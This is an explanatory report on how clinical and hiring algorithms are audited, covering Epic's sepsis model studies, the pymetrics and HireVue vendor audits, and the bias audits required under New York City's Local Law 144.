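The scores and outcomes showed that the model performed badly at Michigan, but not why. Singh explained the poor performance by how Epic had developed the model. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use differently. It had also set the start of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics, so the model learned to predict the cases clinicians recognised, when they recognised them. Singh added that Epic's own analysis was not wrong, since the two sides had defined sepsis and its timing differently. Some later evidence fits this account. Dutta and colleagues mention a study of the same version that defined sepsis by diagnosis codes and found an AUC of 0.83, though at a different hospital.

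The later Michigan study tested whether the model's scores merely reflected what doctors already suspected. Doctors who suspect sepsis order tests and antibiotics, and Wong and colleagues note that the first version of the model used antibiotics as a predictor. According to Dutta and colleagues, the AUC in the Michigan study fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when the researchers counted only scores from before treatment began. Finding the problem required only time-stamped logs and someone who knew which inputs to suspect.

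One health system's records also can't show how a model performs elsewhere. Researchers later compared the model's performance at nine hospitals, using more than 800,000 patient encounters from 2020 to 2022. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses, according to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A poor result at a large academic centre, which treats many such patients, may understate how well the tool worked at a community hospital.

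The 2021 study also did not measure whether the alerts saved lives. Epic pointed to a study at Prisma Health in South Carolina that associated its system with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. Dutta and colleagues found only one study suggesting that Epic's model helped patients, a before-and-after comparison that found 44% lower odds of death in hospital from sepsis. They consider that comparison prone to bias because it identified patients by billing codes and because staff who are looking harder for sepsis will find milder cases.

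### Epic's reply and the second version

Epic objected that the analysis did not account for the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It also said that a threshold of 6 was low and would suit a rapid-response team that "wants to cast a wide net", whereas doctors and nurses on the wards would need a higher one. The objection about the threshold is weak, because a higher one would have reduced false alarms but could only have lowered the sensitivity below 33%, and it would not have changed the AUC. Epic's objection about tuning is stronger, since a model fitted to three other health systems might well improve with adjustment.

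The company also denied that the model was secret. It said that administrators at customer hospitals could see the full formula and its inputs, and that customers could read about the model's training and accuracy on an Epic website. The researchers had complained that the performance documents were confidential and that no outside experts had reviewed them. Both statements can be true, because customers could read the documents while researchers and patients elsewhere could not.

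Epic released a second version in 2022. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reported from company documents that Epic now recommended training the model on a hospital's own data before clinical use. The new version replaces the old formula with a combination of many small decision trees. It also uses Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition based on organ dysfunction around the time of a suspected infection. An Epic spokesperson said that Sepsis-3 did not exist when the company built its first model, according to a report in the AI Incident Database.

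In August 2025, by Epic's count, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, and more than 100 organisations still used the first.

### Tests of the second version

Hospitals have been able to validate the second version locally, although the 2021 editorial warned that more complex models might make this impossible. The second version is harder to interpret than a weighted formula, but hospitals have tested it in the same way, by comparing scores with outcomes. In 2025, Currey and Tarabichi tested both versions in a safety-net hospital's emergency department and found an AUC of 0.90 for the new one and 0.77 for the old.

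Three more tests followed in 2026. Wong and colleagues studied four health systems, including Michigan, just after each had switched to the new version. Dutta and colleagues studied the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system in the northeastern US. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) covers the three hospitals of Tufts Medicine in the Boston area. All three teams used the Sepsis-3 definition, with some differences in detail, and reported results at a sensitivity of about 60%, so their findings are roughly comparable.

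| Study | Hospital encounters | Trained on local data? | AUC per encounter | Flagged encounters with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | 227,091 | Yes | 0.82 to 0.92 | 13% to 26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | 198,494 | Yes | 0.89 | 20% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 31,951 | No | 0.86 | 14.5% |

Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same patients, and the new one had a higher AUC at every site. The old one's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The new one remained useful, with AUCs from 0.80 to 0.90, even when they counted only scores from before clinicians had ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test (a blood test doctors order when they suspect sepsis). They found no sign that it worked disproportionately worse for any group by age, sex, race or ethnicity.

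Most alerts are still false, and a result at one hospital doesn't reliably predict the result at another. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. Tuttle and colleagues report that Epic recommended starting at 25. At 25, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and Emory would have caught more than 60% but with more false alarms than at 37.

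The sensitivity figures also leave out some patients. On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues discarded scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available, and they excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time. This removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. Including them lowers the share of cases there in which the model gave a usable warning from 60% to about 42%. A hospital deciding how far to rely on the tool needs the lower number, although it may be unfair to blame the model for patients who arrived already very ill.

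Dutta and colleagues show how much depends on the definition of sepsis. They applied three definitions to the same patients and the same scores:

- Sepsis-3, on which the hospitals had trained the model, gave 5,832 cases and an AUC of 0.89.
- A definition based on Medicare's measure of hospital quality gave 2,366 cases and an AUC of 0.94.
- The CDC's surveillance definition gave 3,881 cases and an AUC of 0.85.

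At a threshold of 9, the model flagged 21% of encounters and caught 82% of the Sepsis-3 cases. About 11% of those alerts were correct under the Sepsis-3 definition and about 6% under the CDC's. An auditor who had not chosen a definition beforehand could have reported whichever result suited the client.

The tool can also influence the records used to judge it. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as a case only if clinicians ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert may prompt those orders and so help its own prediction count as correct, while a patient whose sepsis nobody treated never counts as a miss. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk, since the model was live during their study, though sepsis rates at their sites did not change after the switch. Mass General Brigham and Tufts avoided the first of these problems by running the model silently, storing the scores without showing them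 to clinicians. A hospital that wants clean evidence should do the same for a few months before it turns on the alerts.

Tuttle and colleagues also question the usual way of scoring these tools. Their per-patient analysis used the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, the highest score of the whole stay. The median stay was 4.7 hours without sepsis and 6.8 days with it, so the model had few chances to raise a false alarm. When Tuttle and colleagues instead judged the scores hour by hour, according to whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and false alerts rose from 6 to 24 for every true one. Muting further alerts for eight hours after each alert, as many hospitals do, lowered the AUC to 0.53, probably because early false alarms muted later correct ones.

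The other two teams also scored individual predictions and got better results, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 over a 12-hour horizon and 0.84 over 8 hours. Unlike Tufts, their hospitals had trained the model on local data, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, hospitals in the study by Wong and colleagues would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis in the next 12 hours.

Other sepsis tools may be more accurate. Wong and colleagues say that the second version generally scores below the published results for three rivals, COMPOSER, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System and Sepsis Watch, but above simpler clinical scores in common use. These comparisons are loose because results depend heavily on how common sepsis is in the data and how researchers define a case, as the 2025 review *Transforming sepsis management* points out. A hospital choosing between two tools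 would learn more by running both on its own patients without showing staff the alerts.

### Federal rules on disclosure

Between the first study and the 2026 tests, the federal government began requiring some of the background information that Singh had needed. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, certifies patient-record software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals rely on it to take part in some Medicare programmes, and certified products serve more than 96% of hospitals, according to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*.

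In January 2024, ONC (2024) issued a rule requiring developers of certified software that supplied a predictive tool to give users 31 "source attributes", often called a model card, starting in January 2025. These covered who built and funded the tool, its intended use, training data and known risks, how the developer had validated it, and plans for monitoring. Developers also had to apply risk management to the tools.

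ONC is now withdrawing both duties. In December 2025 it proposed to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria and to drop the model cards. The final rule, announced on 26 October 2026, removes only 14 criteria but still drops the model cards. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) describes the rule as significantly scaled back. The change takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026), so the old requirements still apply in early December.

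ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the model cards, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms falls under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and federal anti-discrimination rules. The department expects the whole rule to save $1.55 billion. A large majority of public comments opposed removing the cards. Some commenters argued that the main readers were hospitals' purchasing, governance and safety teams. That seems right, since a description of training data is useful to a committee deciding whether to buy a tool but of little use to a nurse during a shift. Nonalgorithmic adds that many decision-support tools in patient-record software fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices.

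A hospital can still repeat Michigan's test after the withdrawal, because it has its own scores and outcomes. But the withdrawal may make a bad result harder to explain. Singh could trace the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures only by knowing how Epic had defined sepsis. After 28 December, a hospital will have a right to such information only if its contract grants one. Nonalgorithmic recommends putting the 31 items into purchase agreements and requiring them again with every model update. A large health system can probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital may have to accept the vendor's standard terms.

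## Two hiring-software vendors commission their own audits

In 2020 pymetrics and HireVue, two companies that sell software for screening job applicants, paid outsiders to examine their products, whereas Michigan Medicine tested a tool it had bought. Both companies got favourable results, although their auditors worked very differently.

Both audits relied on the four-fifths rule, from guidelines that US agencies issued in 1978. An auditor calculates a group's impact ratio by dividing its selection rate by that of the most selected group. If 75% of men and 70% of women pass an assessment, the impact ratio for women is 0.70/0.75, or 0.93. A ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact, meaning a seemingly neutral procedure puts one group at a disadvantage. Such a ratio is a reason for closer scrutiny but does not prove illegal discrimination.

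### A university team examines pymetrics' code

Applicants to pymetrics' clients played 12 online games intended to measure traits such as willingness to take risks. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to pick out applicants who played like the client's best employees, usually 50 to 100 people. It then tested the model on a "bias group", typically more than 10,000 earlier players who had volunteered their gender and race. The company said it released a model only if every group's impact ratio was at least 0.8.

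Computer scientists at Northeastern University checked that claim in the summer of 2020. The contract fixed the criterion, and within it the team set itself five questions, as Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, explain:

- Does the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly to two genders and five racial and ethnic groups?
- Do the models use race or gender as an input?
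- Could a client supply doctored data and get a biased model past the test?
- Does pymetrics have checks against mistakes or misconduct by its own staff?
- Does the way it prepares data distort the fairness test?

The company gave the team source code, internal manuals and eight of the notebooks in which its data scientists build models. One was a blank template and seven came from real clients, but only one included the full data. The team also watched an employee build and deploy a model, to confirm that the code it had read was the code in use.

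The code applied the rule correctly, and the models did not use race or gender. The team also posed as a dishonest client and tried several tricks, including feeding the system data skewed towards white men. Each time, the software either produced a model that met the rule or produced no model. The staff checks were weaker in principle, because nothing in the software stopped a data scientist from uploading an untested model. Pymetrics relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the team considered reasonable protection.

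Data preparation took the most analysis. When a player skipped part of a game, pymetrics filled the gap with the median value for all players. Black players had more gaps than others, and groups often played differently, so the median could misrepresent them. *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, the report to the company by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, compared this method with six others and found it the worst at restoring real values. The team then retested one client's model on data filled in by the better methods. The model still met the four-fifths rule at every cut-off up to the 80th percentile, including the two pymetrics normally used. The team concluded that pymetrics had "passed the audit", subject to the limits listed in the report.

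pymetrics paid Northeastern University a research grant of $104,465 in three instalments, according to their contract. The university received all of it before the audit team delivered its findings. pymetrics could read drafts 30 days before publication, ask the team to remove trade secrets, and begin fixing any problems, but it could not edit the findings or stop their release. The team put the contract, the budget and its report online, but left out a section of the report on model training that pymetrics wanted removed. Four of the peer-reviewed paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, though the university team writes that they neither wrote nor altered the audit's methods or results.

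### ORCAA reviews one HireVue assessment

HireVue scored applicants on recorded video interviews and games. Its analysis of faces had drawn heavy criticism, including a complaint to the Federal Trade Commission described in EPIC's *In re HireVue*. The company hired O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a consultancy led by the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, which conducted the audit in April and May 2020.

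ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers only the use of ready-made assessments for people early in their careers, including students. The software gave each applicant scores in eight areas, such as communication and dependability. In the case ORCAA considered, the employer interviewed the highest-ranked applicants, rejected the lowest-ranked and had a person review the rest.

ORCAA worked mainly through interviews. It asked HireVue's staff, a client, a fairness researcher and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates how the tool could fail and what that would mean for them. It arranged the answers in a grid of people and concerns, chose the most serious concerns with HireVue, and helped the company draw up tasks to address them.

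This approach revealed a problem that someone reading the code could easily have missed. HireVue set aside about 5% of videos for human scoring because they contained too little speech, and the share differed between ethnic groups. The main cause was very short answers, such as "I don't know", which minority candidates gave more often. HireVue began scoring those answers by algorithm, which closed the gap in referrals. ORCAA doesn't report whether the candidates' scores rose or fell as a result.

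ORCAA described HireVue's own procedures for adverse impact, under which the company would not release an assessment that showed clear evidence of it. ORCAA did not examine the code or the training data, according to The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021). Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* says that ORCAA did no independent analysis of HireVue's data. ORCAA's main finding, that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues", therefore depended on HireVue's records of its own tests. ORCAA also relied on the company's statements about which follow-up tasks it had completed.

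### The dispute over HireVue's announcement

HireVue (2021) quoted that finding in a press release on 12 January 2021 and called the assessment "a representative use case". But ORCAA had written that the case was "not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business overall". Anyone who wanted to compare the two documents first had to sign a legal agreement, according to VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*. Brookings calls it a nondisclosure agreement.

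HireVue's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, replied that the company had made the report publicly available and that the press release had specified the scenario. Zuloaga also said the scenario overlapped substantially with the assessments most candidates took. Chief executive Kevin Parker denied any mischaracterisation. O'Neil told The Markup that she could not comment, and ORCAA's chief strategist, Jacob Appel, linked the complaints to the lack of legal standards for releasing audits.

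HireVue named the use case in its press release, so it was not making a claim about every product. But the word "representative" could lead readers to extend the result to the rest of the business, which ORCAA had specifically warned against. Northeastern had some protection against this because its contract required pymetrics to get written approval before using the university's name in publicity, except in a first press release about the project's existence and purpose. With a similar clause, ORCAA could have had the word removed.

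### Who chose the questions

A vendor that chooses an audit's questions can get a favourable result without interfering in any test, simply by picking a standard it already expects to meet. pymetrics had built its software around the four-fifths rule, and the audit contract defined fairness by that rule. The audit team agreed not to question the rule or the racial categories, and not to test combined groups such as Black men or Asian women.

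Wilson and colleagues reply that regulators, not pymetrics, had proposed the rule, and that an auditor needs a clear criterion before starting. They add that pymetrics was interested in testing combined groups but could have faced legal disputes if it chose a less accurate model to meet a standard outside the regulations. These are fair points, and the team made a serious attempt to break the system. But the tests were less secret than the team's account suggests. They write that pymetrics knew little about the tests beyond the possible use of synthetic data, but the contract had already described training samples that were 90% or 100% white men.

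The objection applies less clearly to HireVue. Zuloaga said that the company placed no limits on access and that ORCAA had asked to focus on a single use. ORCAA says it encouraged HireVue to pick a "challenging" one. By Zuloaga's account, then, the code went unexamined because of ORCAA's method, not because HireVue restricted access. But auditors differ in what they ask, so a vendor that can choose its auditor has less need to choose the questions.

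Outsiders disagreed about the two audits. Brookings considers the pymetrics audit much more thorough than ORCAA's, which it suggests might count only as a case study or review under clear standards. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) presents the pymetrics audit as an example of accountable AI done well. Ryan Carrier, who runs the audit-training organisation ForHumanity, told HR Brew in *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022) that, given the lack of standards, neither company's report was an audit.

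Neither team tried to establish everything an employer or applicant might want to know:

| Question | pymetrics | HireVue |
|---|---|---|
| Did the auditors run their own fairness tests? | Yes, with the full data for one client's model | No |
| Did they cover models customised for clients? | No | No |
| Did they check whether scores predict job performance? | No | No, only whether scores matched those from human reviewers or psychometric tests |
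| Did they study how employers use the scores? | No | They assumed one way of using them |
| Did they analyse results for real applicants after launch? | No | No |

The gap in the evidence on job performance is large, since a tool that picked applicants at random would usually pass the four-fifths rule. ORCAA found that HireVue's models accurately predicted the scores trained reviewers would have given. This is evidence that the software imitates reviewers, but not that the reviewers choose good employees. HireVue (2021) also published an audit by an industrial psychologist, which covers evidence of fairness and test bias.

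Wilson and colleagues considered themselves unqualified, as computer scientists, to judge the validity of pymetrics' games. The company showed them its validation results in a confidential presentation, and they urged the company to publish those results. In *A Silicon Valley Love Triangle*, Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury (2021) propose a different kind of hiring audit that would identify the assumptions used to justify such a tool. For pymetrics, one assumption is that how people play a game is related to how they will work.

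### What four million applications showed

Six years later, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4.2 million real applications to pymetrics' clients, covering 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. pymetrics supplied the data under an agreement that gave it no power to edit, restrict or veto the research.

With all applications pooled, the software recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. pymetrics had published a similar pooled analysis. Pooled rates can hide opposite results in different jobs. If one model recommends 80% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants, and another does the reverse, the pooled rates can be equal even though each model fails the rule.

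Bommasani and colleagues therefore tested each position separately and required the difference to be statistically significant. They found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions with enough data and against Asian applicants in 5.3%. The affected positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants. If the software had recommended those applications at the same rate as applications from the most selected group, it would have recommended 11,513 more of them.

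These figures are limited because about 60% of applicants gave no race and many lived in other countries, where the US four-fifths rule has no legal force. The researchers also left out positions where too few applicants reported their race, so they could have missed further cases.

The results do not contradict the Northeastern audit, which checked whether the code tested models correctly before release. A model can pass when tested on a bias group of earlier players and fail on the people who apply for a particular job. Wilson and colleagues had warned that they could not directly audit whether the bias group resembled job seekers. They took some reassurance from pymetrics' promise to retest models on real applicants and replace any that failed. The contract provided for a walk-through of the company's review of models after about a year in use. But the team did not audit the retesting,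 which should have caught the positions Bommasani and colleagues later identified.

pymetrics' own instructions, which the auditors quoted in their report, called for a separate adverse impact test for each position and location. An audit of whether the company followed those instructions after launch would have used the same fairness rule and might have reached a much less favourable conclusion.

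An audit of one model at a time also can't show what happens when many employers use the same vendor. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, more than Bommasani and colleagues would expect if the decisions were independent.

### After the audits

Harver, another hiring-software company, acquired pymetrics in August 2022. *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Harver did not respond to a request for comment on the 2026 findings. Frida Polli, one of the paper's co-authors from pymetrics, became Harver's chief data scientist. In Bloomberg Government's *Workplace AI Vendors, Employers Rush to Set Bias Auditing Bar*, she defended vendor-level audits on the grounds that a change to the algorithm would affect every client. That is a good reason to examine shared code once, but pymetrics trained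 models for particular jobs, so clients could still get different results from the same code.

The Northeastern team does not appear to have repeated its audit. Wilson's list of collaborative audits in *Algorithm Audits* includes only the one from 2020. Harver later commissioned a different kind of audit, for New York City's law on hiring tools. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2025) covers Harver's Soft Skills Platform, probably the successor to the pymetrics product.

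HireVue stopped building facial analysis into new assessments in early 2020, before ORCAA began its audit, and removed it from older ones as they came up for annual review. In January 2023, HireVue began new outside audits under the rules then proposed for New York's law. These covered race, gender and combinations of the two across several job levels and uses, whereas ORCAA had examined a single case. They did not repeat ORCAA's interviews, and there is no sign that ORCAA returned to check the unfinished tasks. HireVue now also sells an AI Interviewer, which it promotes in *Speed without science is a liability*. An employer considering that product can learn little about it from a review of assessments HireVue sold in 2020.

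## New York City's law requiring bias audits of hiring tools

pymetrics and HireVue commissioned their audits voluntarily, and each had a say in what the auditors examined. In New York City, Local Law 144 forbids employers to use certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The city also prescribes the calculation, so an employer or vendor can't pick a more convenient measure of fairness.

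The City Council passed the law in late 2021. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces it, published two drafts of the detailed rules and held a hearing on each before it adopted a final version in April 2023. The rules took effect on 5 July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), New York was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

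### Which tools and employers the law covers

The law applies to an "automated employment decision tool". Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), such a tool produces a score, ranking, tag or recommendation about a candidate, and a computer at least partly determines which inputs to use and how much weight to give each one. The definition excludes software that only transcribes an interview and scoring systems whose weights a person set by hand, even if those weights are deliberately discriminatory.

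The tool must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. DCWP counts three situations:

- The employer relies on the tool's output alone.
- The employer uses other criteria too, but gives the output more weight than any of them.
- The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's decision.

Suppose two employers license the same résumé-scoring software. One invites the 50 applicants with the highest scores to interview, so it needs an audit. The other doesn't need one because it gives the score and a recruiter's rating equal weight. An applicant couldn't tell from the job adverts which employer the law covers.

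*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) analysed the 46 public comments on the second draft. Civil society groups often asked DCWP to drop the "substantially assist" test, warning that employers could use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry commenters wanted to keep the test, and DCWP kept it.

The law covers tools used to screen résumés at the start of the process or to choose staff for promotion, even if they don't make the final decision. It applies to jobs based in the city, including remote jobs attached to an office there. It binds employers and employment agencies but not vendors, mainly because the city has little power over software companies based elsewhere.

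### The auditor and the employer's duties

DCWP requires an auditor capable of "objective and impartial judgment". It disqualifies anyone who has helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, who works for the employer or the vendor during the audit, or who has a direct or material indirect financial interest in either company. DCWP does not mention the auditor's fee, so a firm the employer hires can qualify, as it would under the certifiers' definition of a third party.

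Auditors need no licence or accreditation. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the rules also let auditors decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

The employer has four main duties:

1. It obtains an audit before using the tool, and it stops using the tool if the latest audit is more than a year old.
2. It publishes the date of the audit, a summary of the results, an explanation of the data and the date it began using the tool. These go on the careers section of its website and stay there for at least six months after the last use.
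3. It notifies candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The notice can be on the website, in the job advert, or in a letter or email.
4. It publishes what data the tool collects, where they come from and how long it keeps them, and it answers written requests for this information within 30 days.

The notice must explain how to request a different selection process or a reasonable accommodation, if one is available. But the law doesn't require the employer to offer an alternative, so a candidate who objects to the software may be able to avoid it only by not applying.

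Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, the top fine charged every day for one violation. The law doesn't specify whether a violation means one tool, one job advert or one applicant, so the true maximum is unclear. Job seekers cannot sue under the law.

### How the auditor calculates the impact ratio

The auditor uses the selection rate for tools that select candidates or sort them into groups, and the scoring rate for tools that score candidates.

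- Selection rate = selected candidates in the group ÷ all candidates in the group
- Scoring rate = candidates in the group who score above the median of the whole sample ÷ all candidates in the group
- Impact ratio = the group's rate ÷ the highest rate of any group

Suppose 400 men and 300 women apply, and the tool selects 200 of the men and 120 of the women. The selection rate is 200/400, or 50%, for men and 120/300, or 40%, for women. The men's impact ratio is 1 because they have the highest rate, and the women's is 0.40/0.50, or 0.80.

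This tool barely meets the four-fifths guideline of 0.8. If it had selected one fewer woman, the ratio would have been 0.79. The gap in selection rates is also unlikely to be due to chance. If the tool were equally likely to select men and women, a gap of ten percentage points or more would appear in only about 1% of samples of this size. A ratio of 0.80 is therefore weak evidence that a tool treats two groups alike.

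Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, whether 0.8 or any other figure. In guidance quoted by Wright and colleagues, DCWP says the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results". In one of the rule's worked examples, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" has an impact ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. An employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, although other laws against discrimination would still apply. Auditors' clients care about the 0.8 ratio because of those other laws. Nine of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed called it a flawed target that they had to address to satisfy clients.

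Some auditors add their own verdict. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. One auditor marked tools as "passed" even where race or sex data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool.

The scoring rate has a further weakness, because employers rarely interview everyone above the median. Suppose a tool scores the same 700 applicants and the employer interviews the top 70:

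| | Men (of 400) | Women (of 300) | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above the median | 210 (52.5%) | 140 (46.7%) | 0.89 |
| Score in the top 70 | 50 (12.5%) | 20 (6.7%) | 0.53 |

The audit must report the 0.89 but not the 0.53, the figure that matters to the women who applied. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors report disparities across the whole range of scores.

### Combined groups and small groups

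The auditor calculates the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for each combination of the two, such as Hispanic women. pymetrics' auditors had agreed not to test such combinations. The categories come from the workforce reports that employers file with the federal government. The categories do not include age or disability.

DCWP's example of a résumé screener shows that combining sex with race or ethnicity can reveal a lower ratio than either does alone. Women as a whole have a ratio of 0.98, and the lowest ratio for any racial or ethnic group is 0.84, but Native American women have a ratio of 0.79. Only 17 of the roughly 2,600 applicants are Native American women, and the tool selected seven of them. If it had selected eight, their ratio would have been 0.90.

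To avoid such unstable figures, DCWP lets the auditor leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In this example, the auditor could leave out the only ratio below 0.8. The summary must still give the group's size, its selection rate, and a reason for the omission, so a reader could calculate the ratio. Wright and colleagues found that published audits left out 20% of ratios under this rule, mostly for Indigenous groups.

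A small group can also distort other groups' results. In the "culture fit" example, three of the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men scored above the median, and their rate of 75% is tied for the highest. They make up 2.4% of the sample, slightly too many to leave out. If the fourth man had also scored above the median, the highest rate would have been 100%, and the ratio for every other combined group would have fallen by a quarter.

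Auditors don't always apply the formula in the same way. Since the highest rate is the denominator, no ratio should exceed 1, but Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio above 1 in 54% of audits. In those audits, the auditors had generally differed on which groups to consider when looking for the highest rate.

### Missing demographic data

Many applicants do not state their race or sex. The auditor leaves them out of the ratios and reports only how many there are. Of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues analysed, 83% lacked this information for some applicants, and in several the applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest.

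Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much applicants whose group is unknown could change the results. Suppose a group has n known applicants, the tool selected s of them, and there are x applicants whose group is unknown. In the extreme case where all x belong to this group, its selection rate would be s/(n + x) if the tool selected none of them and (s + x)/(n + x) if it selected them all.

If we add 100 applicants of unknown sex to the earlier example, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 30% (120/400) to 55% (220/400). The published impact ratio would still be 0.80, though the actual ratio could range from 0.60 to 1.10 if the men's rate stayed at 50%.

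On this calculation, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 once applicants with unknown demographics were counted. This is a worst case, since those applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When Gerchick and colleagues assumed that they had the same demographic mix as the known applicants, the share fell to 28%. Auditors might be able to narrow the range by also reporting how often the tool selected these applicants, which the law doesn't require.

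Some auditors and clients have guessed at missing demographic data. According to Groves and colleagues, the city's rules prohibit this, but interviewees said that auditors often inferred race and gender from names. One client with no data on gender assumed that half its applicants were women because about half the US population is.

### Historical, pooled and test data

An audit normally uses historical data, meaning records of how the tool assessed real candidates. These can come from one employer or from several that use the same tool. DCWP calls anything else test data, and it allows test data only when there are too few historical records for a statistically significant audit. The rule includes three examples:

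| Employer's or agency's experience with the tool | Its own records alone | Pooled records from several users | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | Not available | Allowed | Allowed |
| Six months, with too few cases | Not enough | Allowed if it gives the auditor its own records | Allowed |
| Three years, with enough cases | Allowed | Allowed if it gives the auditor its own records | Not allowed |

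Pooling makes audits possible for employers with few applicants, but it can hide a bad result at one employer, just as pymetrics' pooled figures hid adverse impact in particular jobs. An employer has to give its records to the auditor "for use and consideration", but the published summary need not show what share of the data came from that employer, and Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell. They also noticed that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had posted audits of HireVue tools that probably included results from the same analyses. Someone applying to Burlington might therefore learn little from its audit about how the tool treats Burlington's applicants.

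About 75% of the audit reports used historical data and 16% used test data. Gerchick and colleagues could not identify which type the rest used. Some of the test data were worthless. In at least one audit, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, so the results showed nothing about the tool. In another, every group had the same selection rate.

Audits that use real data can also be manipulated. An auditor may exclude certain periods as long as the summary discloses it, and DCWP gives almost no guidance on sampling. One interviewee told Groves and colleagues that an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results".

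### How many employers posted audits

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for bias audits as a job seeker might. The researchers drew a random sample of 391 employers, mostly from companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates or that ranked among the top internship providers. The students spent up to 30 minutes searching each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask what the students had missed.

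The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%). Among the 267 employers with a job open in New York, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The sample leans towards professional jobs. The true number of notices may be higher, because the students couldn't see notices that employers send only after someone applies.

Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" when outsiders can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation. They don't accuse the other 373 employers of breaking the law, since an employer might not use such a tool, might consider its tool exempt, or might have an audit it has decided not to post.

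Other searches also found few audits. Fleischer-Black, in *NYC AI Audit Law*, found five companies' results soon after the law took effect. By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found audits from 31 organisations, including some vendors that were not required to publish them. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The law requires a new audit each year a tool is in use, but only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 had a matching report from 2024.

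Wright and colleagues found that only nine of 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, whereas Gerchick and colleagues found at least one such ratio in 53% of audits. These figures are compatible because an audit can contain 23 ratios, and one low ratio is enough to include it in the 53%. Gerchick and colleagues also had a larger and later collection. All the low ratios they found were for racial or combined groups, and none were for men or women as a whole.

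### What auditors experienced

Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024. Most of the auditors liked the aim of the law but did not think it worked well. Some firms with published audits declined to take part, so the interviews may not represent the whole auditing industry.

Auditors commonly had trouble getting data. The employer has the legal duty, but the auditor often has to persuade the vendor to share data, and the vendor may worry about exposing its system or sensitive data. Nondisclosure agreements between vendors and employers also made data harder to get. One auditor described taking "a very hard stance" with a vendor to get the data. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who work for the audit firm Eticas, also list data requirements and data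 reliability among the problems they met when they built software for these audits.

Some clients first insisted that they must have sent the wrong data, then despaired, and finally accepted the result. Others did not collect data on ethnicity or gender and argued that their tools therefore could not be biased.

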